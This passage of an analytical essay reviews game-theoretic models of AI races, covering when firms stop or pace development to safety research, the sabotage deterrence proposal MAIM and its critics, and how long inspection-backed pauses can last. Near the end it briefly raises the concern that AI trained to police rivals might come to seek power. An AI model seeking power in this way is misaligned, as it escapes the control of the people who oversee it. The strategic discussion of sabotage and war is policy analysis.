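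The firms themselves would prefer to stop earlier. When both advance together, their gains in share cancel out, so they benefit only from the growth of the prize. Two firms that could commit to a common stopping point would therefore choose 1.01 in every row of the table. With a discount rate of 10 percent, an initial prize of 1 a year and γ equal to 1, each firm expects about 5.3 from stopping there. It expects 5 if neither firm develops further and 3.6 if both go to the ceiling.

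Between 1.01 and 3.47, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, so an agreement to stop in that range would need enforcement or a threat against any firm that broke it. Stopping becomes a coordination problem only at the ceiling.

In a fierce contest, the ceiling and floor are too far apart to be much help in predicting the outcome. With γ = 10, which is close to winner-takes-all, the race could end at almost any point from a 22 percent chance of catastrophe to near certainty. The floor is low again because a leader with a small lead already has nearly the whole prize. The proof therefore offers little reassurance in the model's closest case to the decisive victory that Tan and Aschenbrenner have in mind.

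In a second, milder example from Fudenberg and Koh, two producers sell the same good and AI lowers their costs. The gain from further progress shrinks as costs approach zero, because there is less left to save. With a constant hazard of 0.5 and the paper's other values, the floor is 0.511 and the ceiling is 0.588, and the chance of catastrophe by the ceiling is about 25 percent. In a larger market the firms stop earlier, since they already have comfortable margins and a further cut in costs adds proportionally less. How far competition pushes developers thus depends on whether AI mostly improves an existing business or takes customers from a rival.

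### Danger that rises slowly

A higher hazard lowers the ceiling and the floor or leaves them unchanged. In the score contest with γ = 1, raising the initial hazard from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers the ceiling to 1.73 and the chance of catastrophe by that point from 78 to 63 percent. At an initial hazard of 0.8, the firms stop at once. Greater danger restrains them, contrary to Tan's result.

But catastrophe is more likely by the ceiling when the hazard rises slowly than when it rises fast. In this example, the hazard accumulated by the ceiling is the gain minus the initial hazard, divided by the hazard's growth rate, or (0.8 − 0.2)/0.4 = 1.5. If the growth rate is 0.1, the firms may continue for almost 14 years, and the chance of catastrophe by then is 99.8 percent. If the hazard stays at 0.2, there is no ceiling. For firms that are level in the race, the gain from the next step always exceeds the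 danger, even though catastrophe is certain if neither ever stops.

These figures also assume that a firm loses only its future profits in a catastrophe. If both firms regard catastrophe as a further loss equal to everything they would otherwise have earned, the hazard has twice the weight in the rule, and the ceiling drops from 3.47 to 1.73, with a 39 percent chance of catastrophe. If the further loss is at least three times those earnings, neither firm starts. The LessWrong essay bases its argument on ratios of this kind, but a developer that cares only about its shareholders' money would have no reason to adopt them.

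### Stopping together or apart

Fudenberg and Koh show that in any equilibrium, either both firms stop at the ceiling, or they stop at different times and the later one stops below it. In the score contest with γ = 1, a firm whose rival stops first would respond as follows.

| First firm stops at | Second firm stops at | Catastrophe by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.91 | 44% |
| 1 | 2.33 | 54% |
| 2 | 2.79 | 64% |
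| 3 | 3.26 | 74% |
| 3.47 | 3.47 | 78% |

If one firm stops below the ceiling, the other always continues for a while. The two firms therefore won't stop together below the ceiling, because each would rather stop second. The paper also rules out one firm stopping early while the other continues to the ceiling. The firm that stopped early would give up profits without shortening the race, so it would do better to continue to the ceiling too.

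A firm may still choose to stop first, since stopping early makes its rival stop earlier too. When the first firm is further behind, the rival has less of the prize left to win from it, so the danger outweighs the rival's gain sooner. The first firm gives up market share in return for a shorter period of danger. With γ = 1, this trade leaves it worse off, and both firms go to the ceiling in the equilibrium constructed in the paper. When γ is above about 1.8, the first firm does better by stopping early, and the two firms stop at different points below the ceiling.

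That construction fixes by assumption which firm goes first. In practice, each firm would want the other to give way, and the model includes no way to decide which one does.

### What the argument needs

The most demanding requirement is that each firm learns immediately when the other stops. Otherwise, a firm that stops remains exposed to the danger and falls behind until its rival finds out. The same paper shows that long enough delays in finding out can keep both firms racing forever.

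Each firm must also know that the other is rational, that the other knows the same about it, and so on. The second firm stops at the ceiling only because stopping is in its interest, so the reasoning fails if a rival would never stop, or even seems likely never to stop. The proof also assumes identical firms, so it does not cover a rival that gains more from progress or considers it less dangerous.

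The argument assumes that both firms know, and therefore agree on, how likely disaster is at each level of technology. They need not know the exact level at which it would strike. This is still a strong assumption, because developers disagree about whether the danger exists.

This case also requires the danger to end when development ends. Fudenberg and Koh consider a danger that persists, as with Gan's state hazard, where a model remains dangerous in use. Stopping then spares a firm only further increases in the hazard, so it stops when its proportional gain is no more than λ′/(*r* + λ), where λ is the hazard, λ′ is the rate at which it is rising, and *r* is the discount rate. Firms no longer stop because of a high but steady hazard. In the score contest, the ratio λ′/(*r* + λ) can never exceed 0.4, while the gain for firms that are level is 0.8, so there is no longer a ceiling.

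In this version, a uniformly higher hazard would even prolong the race, because firms that already expect disaster have less future profit to protect. Developers who believed that existing AI had put them in grave danger would have less reason to stop building more.

The hazard in the main model also does not depend on how close the second firm is to the frontier. If two firms near the frontier were more dangerous than one, a firm that stopped would make the race safer for its rival. Fudenberg and Koh conjecture that this could encourage the rival to continue longer, which would weaken the step in the proof where one firm's stopping at the ceiling makes the other stop.

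Stopping must also be permanent, unlike the pause that Hassabis and Amodei discussed. If a firm can start again, the proof fails, and a race can go past the ceiling. But the ability to resume could also help, because two firms might stop well before the ceiling if each deterred the other from racing by threatening to race again in response.

Finally, the firms in *Racing to Ruin* cannot make a given level of technology safer. They can advance or stop, but they cannot wait for safety research to reduce the hazard and then continue.

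## The case for pacing development to safety research

Firms that can adjust their speed can pace, advancing only as fast as the safety threshold rises, instead of stopping for good. Dario Amodei urged pacing in September 2026. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit would pace without a government making them. The firms race when the danger is low and may race or pace when it is moderate. When it is high, pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing from every position is not.

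### Speeds, safety and profits

Each firm chooses a speed between zero (pausing) and one (racing) and can change it at any time. Its capability is the total of its past speeds. The safety threshold rises at a constant rate *g*, which is below one, so a racing firm's capability grows faster than the threshold. The hazard is zero until the frontier passes the threshold, and then depends on how far past it the frontier is.

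A firm that pauses above the threshold is still in danger until safety research raises the threshold past the firm's level of development. In *Racing to Ruin*, danger that continued after development stopped could remove the limit on how far firms race. A pause is worth more here because the threshold keeps rising, which eventually ends the danger.

A firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns e^(α*A* − β*B*) per unit of time, so its profit grows at rate α in its own capability and falls at rate β in its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate *r*, and a catastrophe costs them only those profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted everyone else's losses.

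The paper's worked case sets α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5, without giving a unit of time. If one unit is ten years, for illustration, racing adds 20 percent a year to a firm's own profit, a racing rival takes away 10 percent a year, and the firms discount at 30 percent a year. The threshold rises half as fast as a racing firm advances.

### Effective hazard and the two cutoffs

The hazard may rise during a race as the frontier moves away from the threshold. To compare racing with pacing, Fudenberg and Koh reduce this changing hazard to a single number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard under which racing forever, starting from the threshold, would have the same value as under the actual hazard. If *R* is the value of joint racing per unit of a firm's current profit, the effective hazard is 1/*R* − (*r* − α + β).

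In the worked case, the unit of time is ten years and the hazard is proportional to the distance above the threshold. The effective hazard is 0.9, or 9 percent a year. If two firms start together at the threshold and race forever, each gets 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9) = 0.345, or about three and a half years of current profit. If they pace forever, their profits grow half as fast but they face no danger, and each gets 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.40, or four years of current profit.

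Joint pacing is therefore better for both firms when the danger it avoids outweighs the growth it gives up, which happens when the effective hazard exceeds the lower cutoff, (1 − *g*)(α − β). This cutoff is 0.5 in the worked example.

The upper cutoff, (1 − *g*)α, or 1 in the worked case, applies to a leader on the threshold whose rival always races. By pacing, the leader gives up growth of (1 − *g*)α and avoids the danger for as long as it stays ahead. The rival races either way, so β does not affect this cutoff. When both firms slow down, each also regains (1 − *g*)β from the other's slower progress, which is why the other cutoff is lower.

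The paper's main theorem concerns Markov perfect equilibria, in which firms respond only to the current state:

- Below the lower cutoff, racing from every position is an equilibrium. No equilibrium has the firms pace forever from a tie on the threshold.
- Between the cutoffs, racing from every position is an equilibrium, and so is pacing.
- Above the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium. Racing from every position is not, because a leader on the threshold would gain by pacing for a while.

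### What the cutoffs mean for the type of game

A simpler version of the game shows what happens in each range. In this version, the hazard is constant above the threshold, and two firms tied at the threshold each choose once whether to pace forever or race forever. The other values are the same as in the worked case.

| Hazard | Both pace | Both race | Race while rival paces | Pace while rival races | Game |
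|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.30 | Racing pays both |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.26 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.24 | Stag hunt |

When risk is below the lower cutoff, the firms face no dilemma, because both earn more if they both race than if they both pace. Only people whose losses the firms ignore would want them to slow down. The upper cutoff is the critical risk level, because a firm whose rival will pace no matter what prefers to pace only when risk is above it.

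Between the cutoffs, each firm holds back because its rival would react. A firm that broke away would get 0.42 instead of 0.40 if its rival did not respond, but only 0.34 if the rival saw the breakaway and raced too. Pacing in this range is therefore closer to deterrence than to mutual restraint, although nobody has to announce a threat. It breaks down if rivals have to wait too long to observe new models.

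### Why a leader does not slow down alone

Both firms prefer the pacing equilibrium in the worked case, but neither can reach it just by slowing down. Suppose the leader is on the threshold and its rival is 0.1 behind, which is one year of racing. If the leader paces and the rival races, the rival catches up in two years. The leader's profit stays flat in the meantime, because its own progress adds as much as the rival's progress takes away.

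If the rival then keeps racing, the leader does best to race too. The whole plan is worth 0.3396 per unit of the leader's current profit, while racing from the start is worth 0.3448. The plan is worth less because two safe years don't quite make up for the lost lead.

If the rival would pace after catching up, the same slowdown would be worth 0.370. A leader unsure whether its rival would do so should therefore slow down if it puts the chance above about 17 percent. In the equilibria themselves, firms have no such doubt, since each firm's strategy is a best response to the other's actual strategy.

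In other models, one firm's caution has more influence on its rivals. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model of firms choosing between speed and safety. If one firm credibly commits to caution, its competitors should slow down too. Gan finds a weaker response in a model of three labs. When one lab almost stops capability research, the other two cut the share of computing power they devote to it from 50 to 35 percent. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a rival that always races would not respond at all.

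### Leaders, followers and a late start

In the pacing equilibrium, a follower races until it catches up. Slowing down would only make the leader less willing to wait for it. The leader chooses its best response to this, and once the firms are level, their speed depends on where they are:

- Below the threshold, they race up to it.
- On the threshold, they pace.
- A short distance above it, they pause until safety research catches up, and then pace.
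- Further above it, they race forever.

The equilibrium includes the last case because firms far above the threshold would lose years of growth during a pause and remain in danger throughout. With a constant hazard of 0.9, firms level with each other would wait up to about 15 months for safety research to catch up. If that would take longer, they would keep racing.

A leader is less willing to wait than two firms that are level, because waiting also means losing its lead. A leader whose lead equals one year of racing will wait only about six months. Even a leader on the threshold, which can pace without any danger, races forever if its lead exceeds about three years of racing. But above the upper cutoff, a leader on the threshold paces no matter how far behind its rival is.

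A leader above the threshold may also race briefly before it pauses. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which safety research moves at 90 percent of racing speed and the effective hazard is just above the upper cutoff. The leader races further above the threshold, then pauses. Its rival catches up before safety research does, so both firms wait for the research to catch up and then develop at its pace.

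Firms can keep racing even when pacing is an equilibrium. Two firms with the same profits and the same danger ahead could pace if they began at the threshold, or race forever if they began too far above it.

### Faster safety research and more patient firms

Faster safety progress favours pacing because it lets firms advance faster without danger. It also makes a race less dangerous, because the frontier moves away from the threshold more slowly. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the first effect is at least as strong as the second, provided the hazard does not rise at an increasing rate as the frontier moves further from the threshold.

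With a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing becomes an equilibrium once *g* reaches 0.1, and racing from every position stops being one once *g* exceeds 0.55. If the hazard instead starts at zero and grows in proportion to distance, faster safety research may not be enough. With the worked case's profits and discount rate, pacing is never an equilibrium if the hazard rises by less than 2 per unit of distance, even when safety research moves almost as fast as a racing firm. Racing from every position is still an equilibrium if the hazard rises by up to 4 per unit. When the threshold moves almost as fast as a racing firm, firms gain little by racing instead of pacing, but racing also adds little danger.

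Patience had no effect on the stopping rule in *Racing to Ruin*. In the present model it matters, but only if the hazard grows during the race, because patient firms give more weight to the dangerous later years. In the worked case, halving the discount rate from 30 to 15 percent a year raises the effective hazard from 0.9 to about 1.26, which is above the upper cutoff. Racing from every position is then no longer an equilibrium.

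### The threat of a return to racing

Firms might be able to enforce pacing at lower levels of danger with an explicit threat. Fudenberg and Koh examine the simplest one, in which both firms pace until either departs from the agreed path, and then both race forever. They allow for many kinds of profit, as long as a firm's own progress raises its profit by at least a fixed proportion and its rival's progress never raises it.

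They prove that permanent pacing from a tie on the threshold is a subgame-perfect equilibrium exactly when pacing is worth at least as much to each firm as racing at every point along the path. With the profits used so far, this condition gives the same lower cutoff as before. Above that cutoff, the firms could already pace without remembering who had broken an agreement, so the threat does not widen the range in which they can pace.

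The threat of a return to racing cannot restrain a firm that earns more from a joint race than from joint pacing. Any firm that races gets at least the joint-race payoff, because the worst its rival can do is race too, at the top speed of one. Restraining such a firm would take a penalty from outside the race, such as a fine or sabotage.

The proof that the threat works also requires that the hazard never exceed the upper cutoff, (1 − *g*)α, however far the frontier gets from the threshold. Racing is then a best response to a racing rival from every position, so the threat is credible. If the hazard could go higher, a firm might rather slow down than carry out the threat. The worked case violates this condition because its hazard grows without limit, though the main theorem still shows that pacing is an equilibrium there. A constant hazard of 0.9 meets the condition.

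### What every equilibrium has in common

Firms that can respond to the whole history of the race have many more possible strategies. Fudenberg and Koh therefore look for results that hold in every subgame-perfect equilibrium.

Below the lower cutoff, two firms that start level on the threshold race forever in all of these equilibria if they are impatient enough. They are impatient enough if the discount rate *r* plus the effective hazard exceeds (α² + β²)/(α − β), which is 5 with the worked profits. A discount rate of 5 and a constant hazard of 0.3 would satisfy this condition. Patience matters because patient firms might find another arrangement worthwhile, such as letting one of them build a large lead.

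At higher levels of danger, the paper puts an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe by any date. A firm can guarantee itself a minimum payoff by pausing. Its rival, which would also lose everything in a catastrophe, then has a reason to avoid danger, and this protects the firm that paused. Because the firm can count on this protection later, its guaranteed payoff now is higher, and repeating the argument raises it further. No equilibrium can be so dangerous that the firms would get less than this guarantee. The result requires *r* > α and *g* > 0.5, so it does not cover the worked case.

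How much danger this limit rules out depends on how much the guarantee exceeds the value of racing, and the difference may be small. With the profits and discount rate from the worked example, *g* = 0.9 and a constant hazard of 10, the guarantee is no better than racing, so the limit allows as much danger as an unrestrained race, even though the hazard is fifty times the upper cutoff. At a hazard of 20, the guarantee is about 9 percent better than racing, which lowers the limit only slightly.

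Cooperation between firms that count only their own profits does not guarantee safety, because they may cooperate in ways that are more profitable than pacing and more dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium in which the firms take turns, one racing while the other waits. The first turn takes the frontier above the threshold at once. This equilibrium requires a constant hazard between the cutoffs and a discount rate *r* low enough that *r* plus the hazard is below α. With α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5, *r* = 1.2 and a hazard of 0.7, pacing is worth 1.43 to each firm and taking turns is worth more than 5. Each firm's profit grows so fast during its own turn that it accepts the danger and the wait.

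### Safety research as a choice

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety research advances at the same rate whether the firms race or pause, and both firms know that rate. Gan (2026) argues in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

His scenario uses judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation. Its most capable model would be about 57 times as hazardous as a regulator allows, so safety research would have to halve the hazard almost six times. That would take at least 17 months even if a lab devoted all its computing power to safety. If the research were half as productive, it would take about 34 months, longer than the 30 months the scenario allows for reaching that model. Firms that agreed to pace development to safety research would not know how long the delay would last.

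The rate also depends on what developers decide. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a lab that initially devotes 50 percent of its computing power to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. In his scenario, moving computing power from customers to safety research can lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent without delaying any new capability, but customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would otherwise receive during the period.

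If Fudenberg and Koh's firms could make the same choice, a pause would be worth more, because they could use the idle computing power to raise the threshold faster. But a higher threshold protects both firms, so each would prefer the other to do the research.

Better safety research may speed up a race. In Gan's model of three labs, making safety research 25 percent more productive would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if the labs kept their speed. But the labs respond by moving more computing power into capability research, so the probability falls only to 66 percent. Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite conclusion because they assume there is a speed at which progress is entirely safe, and better research raises that speed. In Gan's model, progress is never entirely safe, and better research can reduce the added risk of moving faster.

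### A race with a final prize

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the two firms earn profits continuously and neither ever wins. Adding a final prize, like the one in Tan's model, could make pacing much harder to sustain.

Gan's three labs compete for such a prize. A one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the accumulated hazard by at least 0.083, and the prize accounts for 0.075 of that threshold. When Gan makes the prize independent of speed, the labs slow down enough to reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent. He concludes that a voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold.

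Gan's result is weaker evidence against pacing than it seems. Each lab in the model chooses one research share for the whole period, so it cannot react when a rival breaks a pledge. Such reactions sustain pacing between Fudenberg and Koh's cutoffs. Gan also sets the strength of the contest so that the labs will devote half their computing power to capability research. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain a race that fast, but not how strong it actually is.

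Whether pacing could survive a final prize depends on how small a lead is enough to win. If the first firm to cross a finishing line takes everything, even an immediate response to a rival breaking away may come too late. If two firms start level and have the same top speed, the one that breaks away an instant earlier wins. In Gan's contest, by contrast, a month's head start raises a firm's odds against a rival by only about 8 percent, so a firm whose rival responded at once would gain almost nothing by breaking away.

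## The case for threatening rivals who race ahead

Threatening to resume racing cannot restrain a developer that would rather see both sides race than both hold back, or one that could win before its rival reacted. Some strategists therefore want a punishment worse than the race itself. Their best-known proposal is to damage a racer's project before it succeeds.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

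Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that a state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence has a reason to sabotage the project before it is finished, whether or not it expects the rival to keep control of the system. Losing control would endanger everyone's survival, and keeping it might let the rival dominate everyone else. Tan's argument that a beaten state has no second strike does not apply, because the sabotage comes before anyone has won.

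The threatened action targets the AI project itself and ranges from secret interference with training to open destruction of equipment. A state would act on the threat if a rival made a bid for sole dominance. The clearest sign of such a bid is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that soon after it began, a recursion could take a state far ahead of its rivals or make it lose control.

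They expect stability because each state knows that its own bid would provoke sabotage. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM stops a project before it succeeds, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme. A saboteur can therefore stay anonymous, because the prospect of losing the project deters a racer whoever is responsible. They hope the arrangement would last some years, until states could replace it with one that is easier to verify.

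MAIM is partly a forecast, which Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarises as the claim that great powers will fear for their survival and therefore use force to stop rivals from racing to superintelligence. If that is right, sabotage is likely whether or not any government adopts MAIM as a doctrine. MAIM also proposes ways to make such conflict more predictable. States would agree on a ladder of responses from mild to severe, discuss their red lines, and avoid fortifying their data centres in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. They would also add inspections and ways to check where chips are. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt without some means of detecting and stopping violations.

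### How often sabotage has to succeed

Adding sabotage to the opening game shows how reliable the threat must be. At a 5 percent risk, well below the critical level of 20 percent, a developer that races alone expects 0.95, compared with 0.8 from a joint pause. Suppose its rival may detect the race and sabotage it in time, leaving the racer with 0.4. This is less than the value of a joint pause because the racer also loses some of the AI it already had. If *d* is the chance of detection and successful sabotage, racing is worth 0.95(1 − *d*) + 0.4*d*. This is less than the 0.8 from a joint pause when *d* exceeds 0.15/0.55, or about 0.27.

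An unreliable threat can therefore be enough, because the racer stands to gain 0.15 and lose more than twice as much. If the only punishment were a return to racing on equal terms, *d* would have to exceed 0.45. The table gives the chance needed for other punishments and levels of risk.

| Payoff left to a sabotaged racer | 5% risk | 10% risk | 15% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
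| 0.7 | 60% | 50% | 33% |
| 0.6 | 43% | 33% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 27% | 20% | 11% |
| 0 | 16% | 11% | 6% |

The top row corresponds to an objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND. They argue that a state loses about as much by halting its programme as by having a rival sabotage it, since it loses the programme either way. If so, the state risks little more by racing than by halting, and it would be tempted to race unless it were certain to fail.

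Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a rival determined to race. The rival must spend money and time on protecting its project, which slows its research, and its refusal to negotiate reveals its intentions. Milder sabotage might also steer it away from the most dangerous methods. Most of these advantages come from obstructing the racer. To deter a racer in the strict sense, the punishment has to make it lose more than the project itself, for example through sanctions that continue afterwards.

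### Whether a rival would carry out the threat

A threat deters a racer only if its rival would prefer to carry it out. At a 5 percent risk, a rival that does nothing gets 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285. Suppose successful sabotage restores the 0.8 it had during the pause, minus the losses from escalation. Sabotage is better than doing nothing as long as those losses are below 0.515. Doing nothing becomes worse as the risk rises, so the limit increases to 0.56 at a 20 percent risk and 0.65 at 50 percent. Greater risk therefore strengthens deterrence by giving the racer less to gain and its rival more reason to intervene.

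A rival that is still level with the racer could also respond by racing. At a 5 percent risk, racing would give it a payoff of about 0.62, so sabotage would be its best response only if escalation reduced its payoff by less than about 0.18. A state too far behind to catch up can't respond by racing. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

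War is the greatest harm that sabotage could cause. Suppose that sabotage always works but may start a war, and that war is five times as bad as a safe win is good. If the risk of catastrophe is 5 percent, sabotage is better than doing nothing only when the chance of war is below about 9 percent. If the risk of catastrophe is 50 percent, that limit rises only to about 11 percent.

The value a state assigns to losing the race has a much larger effect. If a state considers domination by its rival as bad as war, it would accept up to about a 96 percent chance of war. Hendrycks and colleagues make nearly the same assumption when they treat a rival's superintelligence as a threat to survival.

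James Fearon disputes that assumption in a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. He argues that AGI could not guarantee that a first strike would destroy a well-prepared nuclear arsenal. A strike that complex would be impossible to test, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its control systems off networks. Even a far richer and better-armed state could not safely invade a nuclear power. If that makes losing the race worth 0.6 instead of 0.3, a rival at a 5 percent risk should tolerate only about a 4 percent chance of war.

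Fearon's argument weakens the case for sabotage, but leaders may not believe it. In the same collection, Karl Mueller writes that what decision-makers expect from AGI matters more than what it can do, so they could still attack if they wrongly believed a disarming strike was near. Leaders could also make the opposite mistake and underestimate the threat. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States build AGI first and then focus on copying and applying it. If Chinese leaders planned to do that, they would not want to sabotage the American project, and an American government that knew this would have little to fear from racing.

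### Choosing a point at which to act

A state willing to act would still need to know when to do so. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats objections he had made earlier with two RAND colleagues. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and in some fields long before others, so no single step would clearly justify an attack. He also doubts that spies could learn enough about a rival's progress to justify starting a war. Each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, and a misreading could start a conflict neither wanted.

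Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully automated AI research is a specific activity and so can serve as a red line. They add that a red line need not be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threshold. States could clarify a vague line through continuing talks, and a mild act of sabotage could serve as a warning if talks failed.

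David Abecassis, another critic, argues that a recursion might reach superintelligence in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections are months to years, and that with enough transparency states could agree on an earlier line. That would leave more time to respond but forbid more ordinary research. A developer could also approach full automation gradually, keeping a few people nominally in charge, so inspectors would have to judge how much of the work those people still did.

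Poor intelligence weakens the threat because some racers escape and some states that pause are attacked by mistake. Suppose a state that pauses has a 20 percent chance of being sabotaged by mistake, which also leaves it with 0.4. Pausing is then worth 0.72 instead of 0.8. At a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, the chance of catching and sabotaging a real racer must exceed 42 percent to deter racing, up from 27 percent. If racers and pausing states were attacked equally often, no chance of attack short of certainty would deter anyone.

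Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information could lead to war, but they attribute the danger to the race rather than to MAIM. They argue that states would be tempted to strike early in any contest for superintelligence, and that agreed red lines and inspections would reduce mistakes. Sarah Kreps, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks the main source of instability is a long period of uncertainty about rivals' abilities. Unusually, she concludes that a faster race might be safer if it were also more transparent.

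### Projects that become harder to stop

The threat works only if AI projects remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja believe they are, because the most advanced systems need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are too large and hot to put underground easily. The developers' information security is poor, and the supply of the best chips depends on a few fragile links. Protecting all of this would take so much time and effort that a developer could fall behind.

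Mazarr replies that neither the United States nor China could strike hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A saboteur may not need to reach that many, since disabling one training project is easier than disabling a country's whole AI industry. But in the opening game, better protection can make the threat too weak to deter racing. If a rival detects 80 percent of races and sabotage works half the time, a racer faces a 40 percent chance of failure, more than the 27 percent needed for deterrence. If better defences reduce the success rate of sabotage to 30 percent, the chance of failure drops to 24 percent and racing becomes the better choice.

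Mueller lists several defences, including intercepting attacks, hiding and strengthening facilities, and keeping spare capacity. A state pays for most of these in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever remains exposed. He also notes that some attacks on AI are very cheap. A low chance of success does little to discourage an attacker who can try again at almost no cost.

In *Against Racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect deterrence to fail eventually. Better algorithms and chips reduce the computing power needed to reach a given capability, and better methods of distributed training let developers spread the work over many places. They argue that developers could therefore pass the capability level at which deterrence had held them without using large data centres. By then, sabotage would have given states time they could use for safety research and negotiation.

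They also see a more dangerous stage before that point. Advanced AI may help developers find and repair weaknesses in their own software, and better surveillance may expose saboteurs. If covert methods stop working before missile strikes do, only the strikes remain. A state might then fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a forbidden system there. Deterrence also fails if one important government does not understand the rules, since it may go ahead without expecting a response.

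Another concern is that states in such a standoff would want AI able to police their rivals and prevail over them, and training it for those purposes might encourage it to seek power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that states would probably train AI to favour their own interests anyway, and that delay gives researchers more time to make it safe. They leave open whether deterrence would reduce the overall risk of losing control of AI, and whether it would be more or less likely than a race to end in nuclear war. They prefer jointly agreed safety rules, with verification and strong enforcement such as severe economic sanctions, which would still be a form of deterrence but less likely to start a war.

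Mazarr would reverse much of MAIM. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects and to protect those projects by hiding, dispersing and strengthening them. He also wants both to keep investing to avoid falling far behind. He argues that nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to win by striking first, while MAIM would make striking first the normal policy.

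His plan is hard to combine with MAIM, because protecting AI projects well enough to make attacks pointless also removes the threat against a state that races ahead. If AI advances gradually, his plan gives up little, since no single lead would be decisive. But if one state could make a sudden leap, its rivals would have promised not to stop it, and its project would be built to withstand their attacks.

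### How long a threat can support an agreement

*Agreements Have a Clock* examines resuming development as a milder response to cheating. Gan applies his analysis to Plan A, a 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project. Under this plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited facilities. In Gan's analysis, such inspections deter cheating only if the other country can still respond in time.

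If the follower cheats, the time available to respond, called the response window, is the time the follower needs to catch up with the paused leader minus the time the leader needs to restart. In Gan's model, the follower begins six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up. This is because it at first makes 81 percent of its progress by picking up the leader's methods, and it has fewer left to pick up as it gets closer to the paused leader.

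The window shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding computing power. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research each year. The leader's visible advantage stays the same, but a follower that starts cheating later catches up faster, in 8.6 months after one year of compliance and 5.7 months after two. An inspection system that took ten months to find cheating would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

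In Gan's illustration of the cost of deterrence, each country gets 2.5 from a joint pause before paying for inspections, 3.2 from cheating without a response, 1 from a joint race and 0.6 from waiting while the other advances. A country caught cheating in time gets 1, as in a joint race. Cheating is therefore not worthwhile if the chance of discovery within the window is at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1), or about 32 percent, the same calculation as for sabotage in the opening game. As the window shrinks, inspectors must work more intensively to maintain that chance. Neither country will spend more than 1.5 on inspections, because that is what it gains from a joint pause instead of a race.

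| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough inspection to each country | Is the agreement worth its cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 when the window has shrunk to 6.9 months, which happens in month 18.9. Inspection could still deter cheating after that, but neither country would pay for it. If inspection cost half as much, the agreement could last through month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, the countries would never sign. If the leader needed two months to restart, the agreement could last only until month 10.9. If the agreement also required both countries to do the same amount of safety research, and inspectors could verify this, it could last until month 25.5.

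Gan does not present these dates as forecasts. The six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time rest on judgments by the AI Futures Project, and he chose the national payoffs and the cost of inspection himself. He also fixes the follower's window for responding to a cheating leader at 12 months. If this window shrinks too, and 12 months of full-speed progress would give the leader a decisive advantage, the agreement lasts only until month 12.4. In his model, inspectors never raise a false alarm, and the cost of inspection does not include the military secrets that inspections might expose.

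Gan also assumes that the leader loses decisively once the follower passes it during the pause, which may make the clock too strict. In his simulation, a leader that waited through a full 36-month pause would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If only that final success mattered, a cheating follower would gain no decisive advantage. On the other hand, a 32 percent chance of discovery may be too lenient. It would leave a cheater worse off on average, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time.

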